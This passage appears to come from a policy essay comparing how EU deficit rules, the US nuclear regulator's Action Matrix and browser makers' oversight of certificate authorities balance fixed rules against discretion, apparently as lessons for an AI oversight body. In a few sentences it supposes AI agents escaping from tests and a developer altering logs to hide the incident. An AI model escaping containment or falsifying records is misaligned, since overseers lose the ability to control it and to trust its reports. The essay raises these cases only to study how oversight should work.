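After the euro crisis began, the EU changed the default for fines. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), once the Council finds that a euro country has not taken effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days.

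In a hypothetical council of six countries, country A faces a fine. The other five have 30 votes in total: B has 10, C has 6, D and E have 5 each, and F has 4. A qualified majority is two-thirds, or 20 votes.

| For the fine | Against | Abstaining | Ordinary vote | Reversed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E, F (20) | B (10) | None | Imposed | Imposed |
| C, D, E (16) | B, F (14) | None | Blocked | Imposed |
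| C (6) | B, F (14) | D, E (10) | Blocked | Imposed |
| D, E (10) | B, C, F (20) | None | Blocked | Blocked |

Under the ordinary vote, the countries protecting A need 11 votes or abstentions, so B and any one other country are enough. Under the reversed vote, they need 20 votes, and abstentions no longer help. In the third row, the fine takes effect even though only one country supports it.

The formal notices of 2003 would have passed under a reversed vote, because at most 30 of the 60 votes were against them and opponents would have needed 40 to block them. But the 2011 regulation reverses the vote only on sanctions. The finding that a country has failed to act, which must come first, still legally needs an ordinary majority. In a separate treaty signed in 2012, euro countries promised to support the Commission's deficit proposals at the earlier steps too, unless a qualified majority of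 them was opposed.

The reform also made the Commission much more powerful, because it may recommend reducing or cancelling a fine if economic circumstances are exceptional or if the country makes a reasoned request. If the Commission recommends cancelling A's fine and C, D and E want to restore it, A pays nothing, because they have only 16 of the 20 votes they need. The same 16 votes would have been enough to keep the fine if the Commission had supported it. Whenever between 11 and 19 of the 30 votes favour a fine, the Commission's recommendation decides the result.

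### Spain, Portugal and "because it is France"

The Council applied the new procedure to Spain and Portugal in 2016. Their deficits for 2015 were about 5 and 4.4 per cent of GDP, and in July the Council found that neither had taken effective action. A fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP would have cost Spain about €2.2 billion and Portugal about €360 million. Both asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the Council accepted the recommendation in August.

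The Commission had already proposed moving France's original deadline of 2012 to 2013, then 2015, then 2017. When the French Senate's television channel asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, about this leniency in May 2016, he answered that it was "because it is France". He added that he knew the country well and that nobody should apply the rules blindly. He may have meant that French politics made rapid cuts unrealistic, which is a judgement about circumstances. But making allowances for French politics is selective enforcement unless the Commission gives the same weight to politics in small countries.

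Outsiders could at least see that the Council had refused to act in 2003 and which countries had supported the Commission. When the Commission itself proposes an extension, no such conflict arises. Pohle (2019) studied why the Commission hesitates to open procedures, starting from the fact that voters do not elect it. An unelected body may be especially reluctant to confront a large country's government over its budget.

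### Did large countries get gentler treatment?

The ifo Institute, a German research centre, counted 165 cases from 1995 to 2015 in which an EU country's deficit exceeded 3 per cent of GDP. The rules allowed 51 of them because of recessions. Of the other 114, France had the most with 11, followed by Greece, Poland and Portugal with ten each. Germany had five. Large and small countries both exceeded the limit often, but these counts do not show how the EU treated each breach.

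Baerg and Hallerberg (2014), in *Rule Bending in International Organizations*, looked directly for unequal treatment. Each year governments sent the EU their budget plans, the Commission assessed them, and the Council could revise the assessment before adopting it. They built a dataset of the Commission's assessments and the Council's revisions from 1998 to 2012, and found that large countries, and countries with more Eurosceptic populations, regularly weakened the Commission's oversight. Baerg (2016), in the London School of Economics article *an uneven playing field*, names powerful countries' ability to alter the Commission's recommendations as a key concern for reform.

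The method's big advantage over counting breaches is that it compares two assessments of the same budget, so a difference between them cannot simply reflect a large country's better finances. The Council might still have had good reasons to revise an assessment, and those reasons might have arisen more often for large countries. The study could also understate the influence of large countries if the Commission softened its drafts because it expected resistance, since the Council would then have had less to revise.

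The data end just as the reversed vote was coming into use, which is too early to tell whether it helped. They also cover written assessments, most of which were not close to leading to a sanction. They are good evidence that a numerical limit did not stop powerful members from influencing how officials described their budgets, but weaker evidence about fines, since no member paid one.

### Fines for false figures

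The EU has fined countries for misreporting their finances. The 2011 regulation allows fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP if a country misrepresents its deficit or debt intentionally or through serious negligence. The Commission opened an investigation into Spain in July 2014 and reported in May 2015, according to Parltrack, a database of EU legislation. The region of Valencia had concealed health spending for years, and in July 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million. In 2018 it fined Austria €26.82 million over hidden debt in the state of Salzburg.

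The Council imposed both fines by an ordinary vote, because the reversed vote does not cover misreporting. The voting rule therefore cannot explain why these cases ended in fines and the deficit cases did not. The small size of the fines probably mattered, since Spain's fine for false figures was less than 1 per cent of what it could have been fined for its deficit a year later. The misconduct also took place at the regional level, so national ministers had less to lose.

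A false figure is also harder to defend than a large deficit. A government can argue that borrowing prevented a deeper recession, but it has no comparable argument for hiding unpaid hospital bills from other members, who rely on its figures. The same may hold for AI incidents. A developer whose agent broke out of a test can argue about what precautions were reasonable, but it would struggle to defend altered logs. Members that won't let an oversight body punish serious incidents might still support penalties for false reports.

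### Was leniency good economics?

France and Germany argued in 2003 that they could not avoid large deficits in a weak economy, RFE/RL (2003) reported. The Commission's growth forecasts partly support their argument. Between spring and autumn, the Commission cut its forecast for that year from 1.1 to 0.1 per cent for France and from 0.4 per cent to zero for Germany. The Commission's own president, Romano Prodi, had called the Pact "stupid" in 2002 because it was so rigid.

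Cutting a deficit in a slump can be self-defeating, as an invented example shows. A government cuts spending by 1 per cent of GDP. Each euro cut reduces output by €1.50, and each euro of lost output costs the government 50 cents in lower taxes and higher benefits. Output then falls by 1.5 per cent, but the deficit falls by only 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 per cent of GDP. If each euro cut reduced output by only 50 cents, as it might in better times, the deficit would fall by 0.75 per cent of GDP. Fining a government for its deficit in a slump would also increase that deficit.

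This is a strong case for giving countries more time, but the Commission had already offered France and Germany another year. The European Central Bank thought even that stretched the rules "to the limit" (*Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, 2003). The remaining disagreement about economics was small. The Commission wanted France to cut its deficit in 2004 by 1 per cent of GDP, after adjusting for the state of the economy, and the Council asked for 0.8 per cent. For Germany the figures were 0.8 and 0.6 per cent. Mainly, ministers refused to put either country one step from sanctions, and slow growth justifies the extra year much better than it justifies that refusal.

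Germany had a better argument. The Commission had accepted its measures in May, and German officials said the deficit had worsened because of lower inflation, revised statistics and other factors rather than new policies. It is hard to justify punishing a government for a result it did not control. But a good economic argument for leniency also has to apply to small countries. The Dutch finance minister complained in June 2003 that France was getting "more lenient treatment" although Portugal had cut its adjusted deficit by 1.5 per cent of GDP in a year, according to a report on vLex.

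### The 2024 rules and their first cases

In 2024 the EU kept both limits but changed how it judges whether a country is correcting its finances. The main measure is now the growth of net spending, which leaves out interest payments and the part of unemployment benefits that rises in a recession, among other things. Governments control this much better than the deficit, which answers Germany's complaint of 2003. But each country now negotiates its own spending path with the Commission, so a powerful member can seek a lenient one before any breach occurs. The reform also reduced the fine for ignoring a formal notice to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, partly because nobody had believed the larger fines would be imposed.

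Since 2025 countries have also been able to use an escape clause for extra defence spending. Nineteen have done so, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*. By November 2026 ten countries were in the deficit procedure. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* reports that the Commission was keeping eight of the procedures on hold, including those against France and Italy, and wanted to escalate the other two, against Bulgaria and Hungary.

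In July the Council opened a procedure against Bulgaria because of a forecast deficit of 4.1 per cent for 2026, which defence spending did not fully explain (BNT, *EU Finance Ministers Voted to Open an Excessive Deficit Procedure Concerning Bulgaria*). In November the Commission forecast the same deficit for Germany, or 3.3 per cent after allowing for defence, but decided not to propose a procedure "at this stage". Libero Quotidiano's *Ue, la Germania sfora sul deficit* quotes an EU official as saying that forecasts leave room for judgement and that Germany often borrows less than it plans. The official denied any link to negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget.

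Forecast uncertainty alone cannot justify treating Germany and Bulgaria differently, because the case against Bulgaria also relied on a forecast. Bulgaria's debt was only 29.9 per cent of GDP at the end of 2025, according to the Bulgarian news site Plovdiv24, whereas Germany's is above the 60 per cent limit. However, the Commission expected Bulgaria's deficit to grow to 4.3 per cent in 2027, and it also spared Lithuania, a small country. A fair comparison would require Bulgaria's deficit after the same defence allowance, and a published margin below which the Commission waits for final figures. The Commission will look at Germany again in the spring.

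The Commission wants to escalate the cases against Bulgaria and Hungary because it sees a significant risk that both will miss this year's requirements, according to Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026). The Bulgarian site Mediapool reported in a headline that the Commission was proposing a fine, but The Brussels Times and Yeni Şafak describe only a proposed finding that the two countries have not taken effective action. Hungary does not use the euro, so it could lose some EU funding but could not be fined. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so if ministers agree to the finding, the Commission will have to decide whether Bulgaria should receive a fine of zero, as Spain and Portugal did.

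## The US nuclear regulator's change from judgement to a published table

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it oversees, but those companies have no vote in its decisions, unlike the EU's finance ministers, who vote on one another's budgets. In 2000 the NRC stopped grading nuclear plants mainly by expert opinion and began rating them with a published table. This change is the closest this field has to a before-and-after comparison of discretion and rules, though an imperfect one because nearly all US reactors switched at the same time and the industry was already changing.

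### Grades and a Watch List

From 1980 the NRC's senior staff reviewed each plant's record every year or two and graded the plant in areas such as operations and maintenance. From 1986 its top managers also met regularly to decide which plants to put on a Watch List for closer attention. No fixed set of facts determined a grade or a place on the list.

In May 1997 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Watch List was not a consistent inventory of plants with problems. *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2013) quotes its main findings. The consultants Arthur Andersen had identified ten unlisted plants with performance indicators similar to those of listed plants. Managers may have had good reasons to leave them off, but nobody outside the agency could check this without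 published criteria.

GAO also complained that the NRC was slow to make companies fix safety problems. Plant owners, meanwhile, worried that subjective grades brought them undeserved trouble with investors and the public. Critics who wanted stricter oversight and companies that wanted less could both support fixed criteria. In 1998 a Senate subcommittee threatened deep cuts to the NRC's budget, and the agency sped up its reforms.

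### How a fault gets its colour

The new system, the Reactor Oversight Process, uses two kinds of evidence. Every quarter, companies report performance indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. That indicator changes from Green to White if there are more than three such shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, and to Yellow and then Red at higher thresholds. Inspectors look for problems that the indicators do not cover, and NRC staff give each problem a colour too.

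For many equipment faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase below one in a million is Green. White starts at one in a million, Yellow at one in 100,000 and Red at one in 10,000.

In an invented example, a broken backup pump raises the yearly chance of core damage by 12 in 100,000 while it is broken. If it was broken for three months, the increase is 0.25 × 12, or 3 in 100,000, which is rated Yellow, while two weeks gives an increase of about 0.5 in 100,000, which is rated White. A company can therefore get a milder rating, without disputing any threshold, by persuading the NRC that the pump failed later than inspectors think.

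Engineers can make these estimates because they have decades of data on pumps, valves and pipes. Nobody has comparable data on how often AI agents escape from tests, so an AI body could not copy the scale directly. It could learn more from how the NRC rates security faults, for which the agency uses fixed criteria instead of a model of accident risk.

### What each combination leads to

The Action Matrix is the table that links colours to responses. The version below combines the NRC's current manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), with the earlier criteria in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025).

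| Column | Ratings before the 2026 change | Ratings since May 2026 | NRC response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green | All Green, or White findings that the company identified itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two White in one area | Any number of other White ratings | An extra inspection |
| 3 | One Yellow, or three White in one area | One Yellow | A larger extra inspection |
| 4 | Several Yellow or one Red | Unchanged | A broad inspection, a letter recording the company's promises and a meeting with the commissioners |
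| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Unchanged | An order to shut down |

The matrix mainly determines how closely the NRC inspects a plant, and has much less effect on what the NRC makes the company do. In column 4, staff should consider issuing a formal order, but only the letter is mandatory. Column 5 requires a shutdown, but no combination of colours puts a plant there. The NRC must first conclude that it lacks "reasonable assurance" that the company can or will protect the public, which is a standard rather than a fixed rule. Deliberate violations also go through a separate enforcement policy. Like the EU's deficit rules, the system is most automatic in its early steps and leaves the harshest measures to judgement.

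### Monticello, 2013 to 2015

The Monticello plant in Minnesota entered column 3 in the second quarter of 2013, after the NRC gave it a Yellow finding over its flood preparations. Inspectors finished the required extra inspection in December 2014 and closed the finding. But in the same quarter the plant received a security finding worse than Green. Together, the two findings met the definition of a repeated problem, which should have put Monticello in column 4.

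NRC managers thought that response was excessive. The company had passed the inspection on its first problem, an inspection of how it found and fixed faults had also gone well, and there was no sign of plant-wide failings. In February 2015 the agency's most senior staff official, the Executive Director for Operations, approved an override that put Monticello in column 2. The plant received a smaller inspection for the security finding and a review of its safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits of the people who run it.

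The current matrix would probably have produced a similar result without an override. The NRC does not publish the colour of such security findings, but it chose the inspection used for White findings. One Yellow and one White finding now put a plant in column 3, and the plant moves to column 2 once inspectors close the Yellow.

### Twenty-three overrides

To start an override, the NRC's regional office writes a memo setting out the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the response the region prefers and the region's reasons. The head of reactor regulation has to agree, and the Executive Director has to approve the memo and inform the commissioners. The NRC then publishes the memo, and staff consider whether the matrix needs changing. Under the current manual, an override can change the response but not the plant's column, so the public still sees the original rating.

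The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* page, last updated in March 2021, lists 23 overrides between 2000 and February 2015, or about three every two years across roughly 100 reactors. Seventeen increased oversight and six reduced it, though two entries for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio seem to describe the same decision.

This record is evidence against the suspicion that companies routinely used overrides to avoid what the matrix required. If outside pressure played a part, some of it may have come from the public. Six of the 17 increases concerned Indian Point, a plant north of New York City with many local opponents. Four of those six dealt at least partly with contaminated water leaking into the ground, a problem that worried residents more than it affected the plant's ratings. But pressure on the colours themselves would not appear in the list, because staff decide the colours before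 anyone needs an override.

The NRC reduced its response most at Waterford in Louisiana in 2006. A backup cooling system's indicator had turned Red, which called for the column 4 response, but the NRC applied the column 1 response because a separate assessment found that the real risk was Green. Outsiders can judge whether that was sensible because the NRC published its reasons, but it withheld the memo on a 2002 override at Oconee in South Carolina on privacy grounds.

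Overrides also became rarer partly because the NRC wrote common exceptions into its manual. After using several overrides to keep watching plants that had just left column 4, it allowed regional offices to continue some extra oversight for a year without an override. The limit is now two years. So a fall in overrides can mean that officials have more discretion within the rules, as well as fewer reasons to depart from them.

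### Differences between regions

GAO examined the new system in *Nuclear Power* (2013) and found that the NRC still relied on its staff's professional judgement. The number of minor violations varied widely between the agency's four regions. From 2000 to 2012, plants in the West had more than two and a half times as many per reactor as plants in the Southeast, according to an Associated Press report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Nuclear Power Plants*.

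In its reply to Congress, the NRC (2013) stressed that these violations had very low safety significance. Green findings do not move a plant to another column, so the regional gap was less serious than it sounds. The gap could still affect how the NRC treated a plant. Under today's rules, for example, 20 findings in a year that involve human performance count as a "theme", and a theme that persists can lead to further inspections. A plant in a region that records more findings would reach 20 sooner.

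Much of the variation came from how inspectors judged whether a fault was "more than minor", which they do before assigning a colour. They normally don't record minor faults as findings. The gap between regions peaked in 2013 and narrowed after the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). This suggests that the gap came partly from differences between inspectors rather than between plants. NRC staff think the effect of the training fades as inspectors leave, and that the screening questions are still open to subjective interpretation.

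The new system publishes information faster, because it can change a plant's rating every quarter, while the old grades took a year or more. But staff can take months to decide a finding's colour, and the plant may need longer to fix the fault. Monticello stayed in column 3 for more than a year and a half. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, criminal and internal investigations delayed one White finding until it no longer reflected how the company was running the plant.

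### Safety since 2000

When the NRC's staff reviewed the system, they compiled 25 years of results. "Precursors" are near misses and equipment faults that significantly raised the risk of core damage.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Precursors per year | Down about 60% since 2000 |
| Sudden reactor shutdowns per year | Average since 2020 about half that of 2000–2004 |
| Findings worse than Green per year | About 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |
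| Indicators worse than Green per year | 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |

Findings are the weakest of these measures because the NRC changed some thresholds for security findings during the period. Precursors and shutdowns are better evidence because the criteria for precursors have stayed fairly constant and shutdowns need little interpretation. Thirteen reactors closed and four started or restarted, but the staff found essentially the same trends per reactor.

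The improvement may have had little to do with the matrix. Sudden shutdowns had already fallen sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the industry to create its own inspection body. Around 2000, many states also opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running reliably. NRC staff credit better maintenance and equipment changes. The agency tried the new system at nine sites in 1999, but six months was too short to show an effect on rare events. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that published criteria made plants safer, though they are good evidence that the criteria did not reduce safety.

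### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, whose published ratings had been good, found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the highly pressurised water inside.

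The indicators measured events such as shutdowns, equipment failures and large leaks. Slow corrosion under a crust of dried acid caused no shutdowns, and the leak stayed below the permitted rate. One sign of the corrosion was that rust-coloured particles were clogging air filters near the reactor so quickly that workers changed them every day or two, instead of about once a month. No indicator counted filter changes, and inspectors who knew of such problems did not recognise what they meant.

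Discretion also failed at Davis-Besse. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy had also given the agency false information about its earlier inspections of the reactor's lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. A panel of experts relying on the same information about the lid might well have missed the hole in it, and more discretion would have given FirstEnergy more chances to argue for delay.

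The NRC rated the corrosion Red and kept the plant under a special regime for about three years. It then changed the whole system, providing for independent assessments of plants in 2004 and giving safety culture a larger role in 2006. Today it can ask a company in column 3 for an independent review of its safety culture, and it expects a company in column 4 to have one done by outsiders. These reviews restored some judgement to the system, since a simple count can't show whether engineers investigate a strange deposit or just clean it off. But they start only after a plant's ratings have fallen, so they might not have caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in time.

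### Loosening the matrix in 2026

Congress, the president and the industry all pushed for the latest changes. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law with bipartisan support, required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its oversight system to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, had sent proposals in October 2024, and NRC staff found that nearly all of them matched suggestions from inside the agency.

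In January 2026 the commissioners approved the staff's main changes to the matrix (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). White findings that a company identifies itself no longer count towards its plant's column, and several White ratings together no longer put a plant in column 3. The staff argued that the first change would encourage companies to look for faults. They supported the second by noting that no plant had reached column 3 through White ratings alone since 2015.

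That record is weaker evidence than it seems. At the end of 2015 the NRC had already raised the number of White ratings needed for column 3 from two to three, so fewer plants could qualify. The threshold may also have made companies with two White ratings careful to avoid a third. If no plant had crossed it in ten years, removing it saves the NRC and the companies little.

The first change is better justified because it rewards companies for finding problems before an accident reveals them. But it also makes it matter much more who found a fault, and old inspection reports often did not make this clear. Staff could only estimate roughly that companies had identified about 20 per cent of White findings over ten years.

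On 25 March the commissioners also approved deep cuts to routine inspections. The NRC expects these and related changes to reduce inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commissioners were more cautious than their staff in some places. They kept a separate team inspection of how companies find and fix problems, though with fewer inspectors and only every three years. But they cut engineering inspections further than staff had proposed. Staff wanted to reduce these from an average of 280 hours a year to 175, while the decision, in a second *Staff Requirements* memo (2026), requires the 175 hours only once every three years. This averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly four-fifths.

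The NRC argues that plants have become safer while inspection hours have fallen by only 7 per cent since 2000, and that many inspections find little. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that companies had largely taken control of areas such as security and emergency planning, according to the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026). An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors still find significant problems that companies miss. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the agency, compared the changes to Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when regulators largely let the plant's owner police itself. The comparison goes too far because US plants will still have at least two resident inspectors, but the concern about less independent checking is reasonable.

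A low number of findings is also poor evidence about the rarest faults. Suppose that corrosion as bad as Davis-Besse's arises once in 2,000 reactor-years. The 95 US reactors would run for 950 reactor-years in a decade, and the chance of seeing no such case would be e^(−950/2,000), or about 62 per cent. A decade without a case would therefore be the most likely result whether or not the inspections were worth having. The approved plan reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the kind that damaged Davis-Besse. Most reactors of Davis-Besse's type have since been fitted with more resistant vessel lids, which makes this cut easier to defend.

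The two sets of changes may also affect each other. If the NRC inspects less, companies will be the first to find a larger share of the faults discovered, and White findings among these will not count towards the companies' column. Ratings could then improve with no change in safety. Ratings already differ little between plants. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in column 1 and the other five in column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

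The new criteria apply to every plant, so none of this is selective enforcement. The industry and the White House got milder treatment by having the rules changed instead of asking for exceptions. The published matrix did not prevent that, but it let outsiders see which thresholds moved, who asked for the changes and how each commissioner voted. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the NRC's chairman, asking the agency to justify each of its recent changes and questioning whether it had assessed their combined effect on safety. The NRC had suspended parts of its yearly review of the oversight system for 2024 and 2025, and it aims to finish a full assessment of the changes in December 2028.

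## Web browsers and the companies that certify websites

Congress gave the NRC the power to order a nuclear plant to shut down. Google, Apple and Mozilla, which make web browsers, have a similar power over certificate authorities, though no law grants it. These authorities vouch for the identity of websites. If Google's Chrome browser stops trusting an authority, people who visit sites certified by that authority see a full-page warning, and the authority's customers soon leave. Authorities have to cancel faulty certificates by deadlines measured in hours and explain each fault in public, but browser makers have no formula for deciding when to drop an authority.

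### Why one bad certificate endangers everyone

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has not reached an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a digital document that an authority signs after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Each browser has a list of top-level certificates, called roots, from the authorities it trusts. If the site's certificate leads back to a root on the list, the browser opens an encrypted connection.

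Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any website, so a careless authority can endanger the customers of a bank it has never dealt with. Boing Boing (2017), quoting the technology site Ars Technica, explains that the holder of a wrongly issued certificate can impersonate the real site and monitor what people send to it. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to spy on hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt within a month.

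The risk grows with the number of authorities a browser trusts. If a browser trusts 50 authorities, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of issuing a dangerous certificate in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent.

### Joint rules and separate decisions

Authorities and browser makers write the basic rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation. A proposal passes only if at least two-thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers support it. The resulting rules, the *Latest Baseline Requirements*, first took effect in 2012. They bind authorities only once browser makers adopt and enforce them.

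Each browser maker then decides alone whom to trust. The published policy of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, lets it remove a root certificate "at its sole discretion" and "for any reason". Mozilla promises to publicise removals for misconduct, and an authority can appeal, but only to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders. Authorities therefore vote on the rules but, unlike the EU's finance ministers, not on their own cases or one another's.

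Browser makers can also go further than the Forum. In 2019 authorities voted down a proposal to limit new certificates to about 13 months. Apple announced the same limit for its browser a few months later, and authorities had to comply because few websites were willing to lose visitors with iPhones.

### From a fault to a decision

An authority has 24 hours to revoke (cancel) a certificate in the most urgent cases, such as when someone has stolen the site's secret key or the check on who controls the web address was unreliable. It has five days for most other faults, such as inaccurate information. Until 2018, the 24-hour limit covered all 15 faults then on the list. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) relaxed the limit because it applied even where there was no immediate threat, and some customers could not replace their certificates in time.

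The deadlines for reports in the table come from CCADB's *Incidents* (2023), guidelines attached to a database that browser makers share.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Investigate a complaint and send preliminary findings | 24 hours |
| Revoke the certificate | 24 hours or five days |
| File a first public report | 72 hours |
| Publish the full report | Two weeks |
| Respond to each public question | One week |
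| Decide whether to keep trusting the authority | None |

The full report must include a timeline accurate to the minute, the root causes, planned repairs with dates, and a list headed "Where we got lucky". The authority posts it on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public website for tracking faults, where anyone, including rivals, can question it. Wilson (2025), in *Reflections on 2025 and Areas of Focus for 2026*, writes for Mozilla that authorities were unsure how to answer rhetorical or anonymous questions.

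An authority that misses a revocation deadline must file a second report, but there is no fixed penalty. Google's *Chrome Root Program Update* (2024) lists four main factors that Google considers: whether the authority understands the root causes, whether it commits to convincing changes by a set date, how it has handled past incidents, and how badly the incident affected security. Google gives these factors no weights and says it does not decide whether to trust an authority based on a single incident, except in egregious cases.

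This leniency towards single faults makes reporting safer for certificate authorities than it would be under automatic penalties, so they have less reason to hide faults. Hiding one is also risky, because authorities record their certificates in public logs that outsiders can search. In Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2024), the Chrome team says incident reports should be "boring", meaning routine.

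### Symantec, 2017

In January 2017 an independent researcher found evidence that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had wrongly issued 108 certificates. As Google investigated, the number of certificates in question grew from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years, according to a passage quoted in Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017). Google also said that Symantec had given at least four other organisations access to its systems without proper supervision. Symantec replied that it had wrongly issued only 127 certificates and that no consumers had been harmed. The two figures partly measure different things, since a certificate can be accurate even if nobody checked it properly.

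Google could not drop Symantec immediately. Firefox data showed that Symantec's certificates accounted for about 42 per cent of that browser's certificate checks. In March Google proposed rejecting the company's older certificates in stages, starting with those valid for more than 33 months. After four months of public debate, it settled on the timetable in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

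In April 2018, eight months later than Google had first proposed, Chrome stopped trusting the first large group of older Symantec certificates, those issued before June 2016. The rest followed that October, though companies could postpone the change on their own computers until January 2019, according to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018). Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Details Plan To Distrust Symantec Certificates*.

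### Entrust, 2024

Entrust lost Chrome's trust because smaller failures accumulated. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome team cited six years of broken rules, unkept promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. In May, Mozilla had published a long list of Entrust's recent problems, and Entrust had apologised, according to a Register report reposted in SoylentNews' *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year*.

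Google announced on 27 June that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued from 1 November but accept older ones until they expired. It later moved the cutoff to about 12 November. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, wrote for Google that the decision was firm but that Entrust might regain trust later. Apple and Mozilla also dropped Entrust, which then sold its certificate business to Sectigo, another authority, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025).

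Entrust could not have calculated beforehand how many failures would lead Chrome to stop trusting its certificates. A published limit of, say, ten incidents would have been clearer, but it would have encouraged certificate authorities to combine several faults in one report or not to report the tenth. It would also have treated an authority that issues millions of certificates like one that issues a few thousand.

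### DigiCert and the court order, July 2024

A month later DigiCert reported that one of its checks on who controls a web address had left out an underscore. Without that character, the address used for the check might coincide with one that an outsider could control. The 24-hour limit applied, and the fault affected 83,267 certificates. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public report on the delay that followed, gives this timeline:

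| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert files its first report on the fault |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It warns customers and starts the 24-hour clock |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones all the revocations |
| 3 August, 20:47 | It confirms that it has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

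Even this exact deadline could be disputed. DigiCert started the clock when it had identified the certificates, and argued that the rules were ambiguous about when to start it. By that count, the court order arrived more than three hours before the deadline and the work took about 118 hours. If the clock started with the first report, the deadline had passed almost 17 hours before the order, and the work took more than 138 hours.

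The court order protected one customer, Alegeus Technologies, but DigiCert delayed revoking certificates for everyone. It had planned to refuse all requests for more time. Once it allowed exceptions, so many customers reported exceptional circumstances that staff could not sort the serious claims from the rest. A critic on Bugzilla argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before warning anyone. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it could have cut off services that people depended on.

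Google was formally strict but lenient in practice. When DigiCert asked about a delay, Google said it had no authority to grant exceptions to the Forum's rules. It added that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that this delay alone would not be cause for enforcement. Google later agreed that some customers had faced difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure. Those difficulties make Google's leniency easy to defend, but DigiCert also knew beforehand that it would probably face little penalty for missing the deadline once.

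Repeatedly giving customers extra time to replace their certificates creates the same problem as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. DigiCert said the main cause of the delay was that most customers still did not replace their certificates automatically. Customers who expect extra time in an emergency have less reason to pay for automation, so they are unprepared again in the next one.

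Browser makers and the Forum have since tried to make the deadline easier to meet. The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029, which makes replacing certificates by hand impractical. A CA/Browser Forum (2025) vote requires authorities to prepare for mass revocations and test their plans every year. Mozilla now requires authorities to warn customers about the deadlines and require their cooperation by contract.

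Mozilla explains in *Enhancing CA Practices* that it restated its ban on exceptions because some certificate authorities had been unsure about it. An anonymous contributor to the policy discussion *MRSP 3.0* wanted consequences from the first delayed revocation. Mozilla instead threatens sanctions, possibly including removal, for repeated delays without sufficient justification, though it still decides what counts as sufficient. The delays have continued. In October 2025 the Chinese authority SHECA (2025) reported a late revocation affecting 6,920 certificates, of which 1,391 were still valid.

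### Removals in 2025 and 2026

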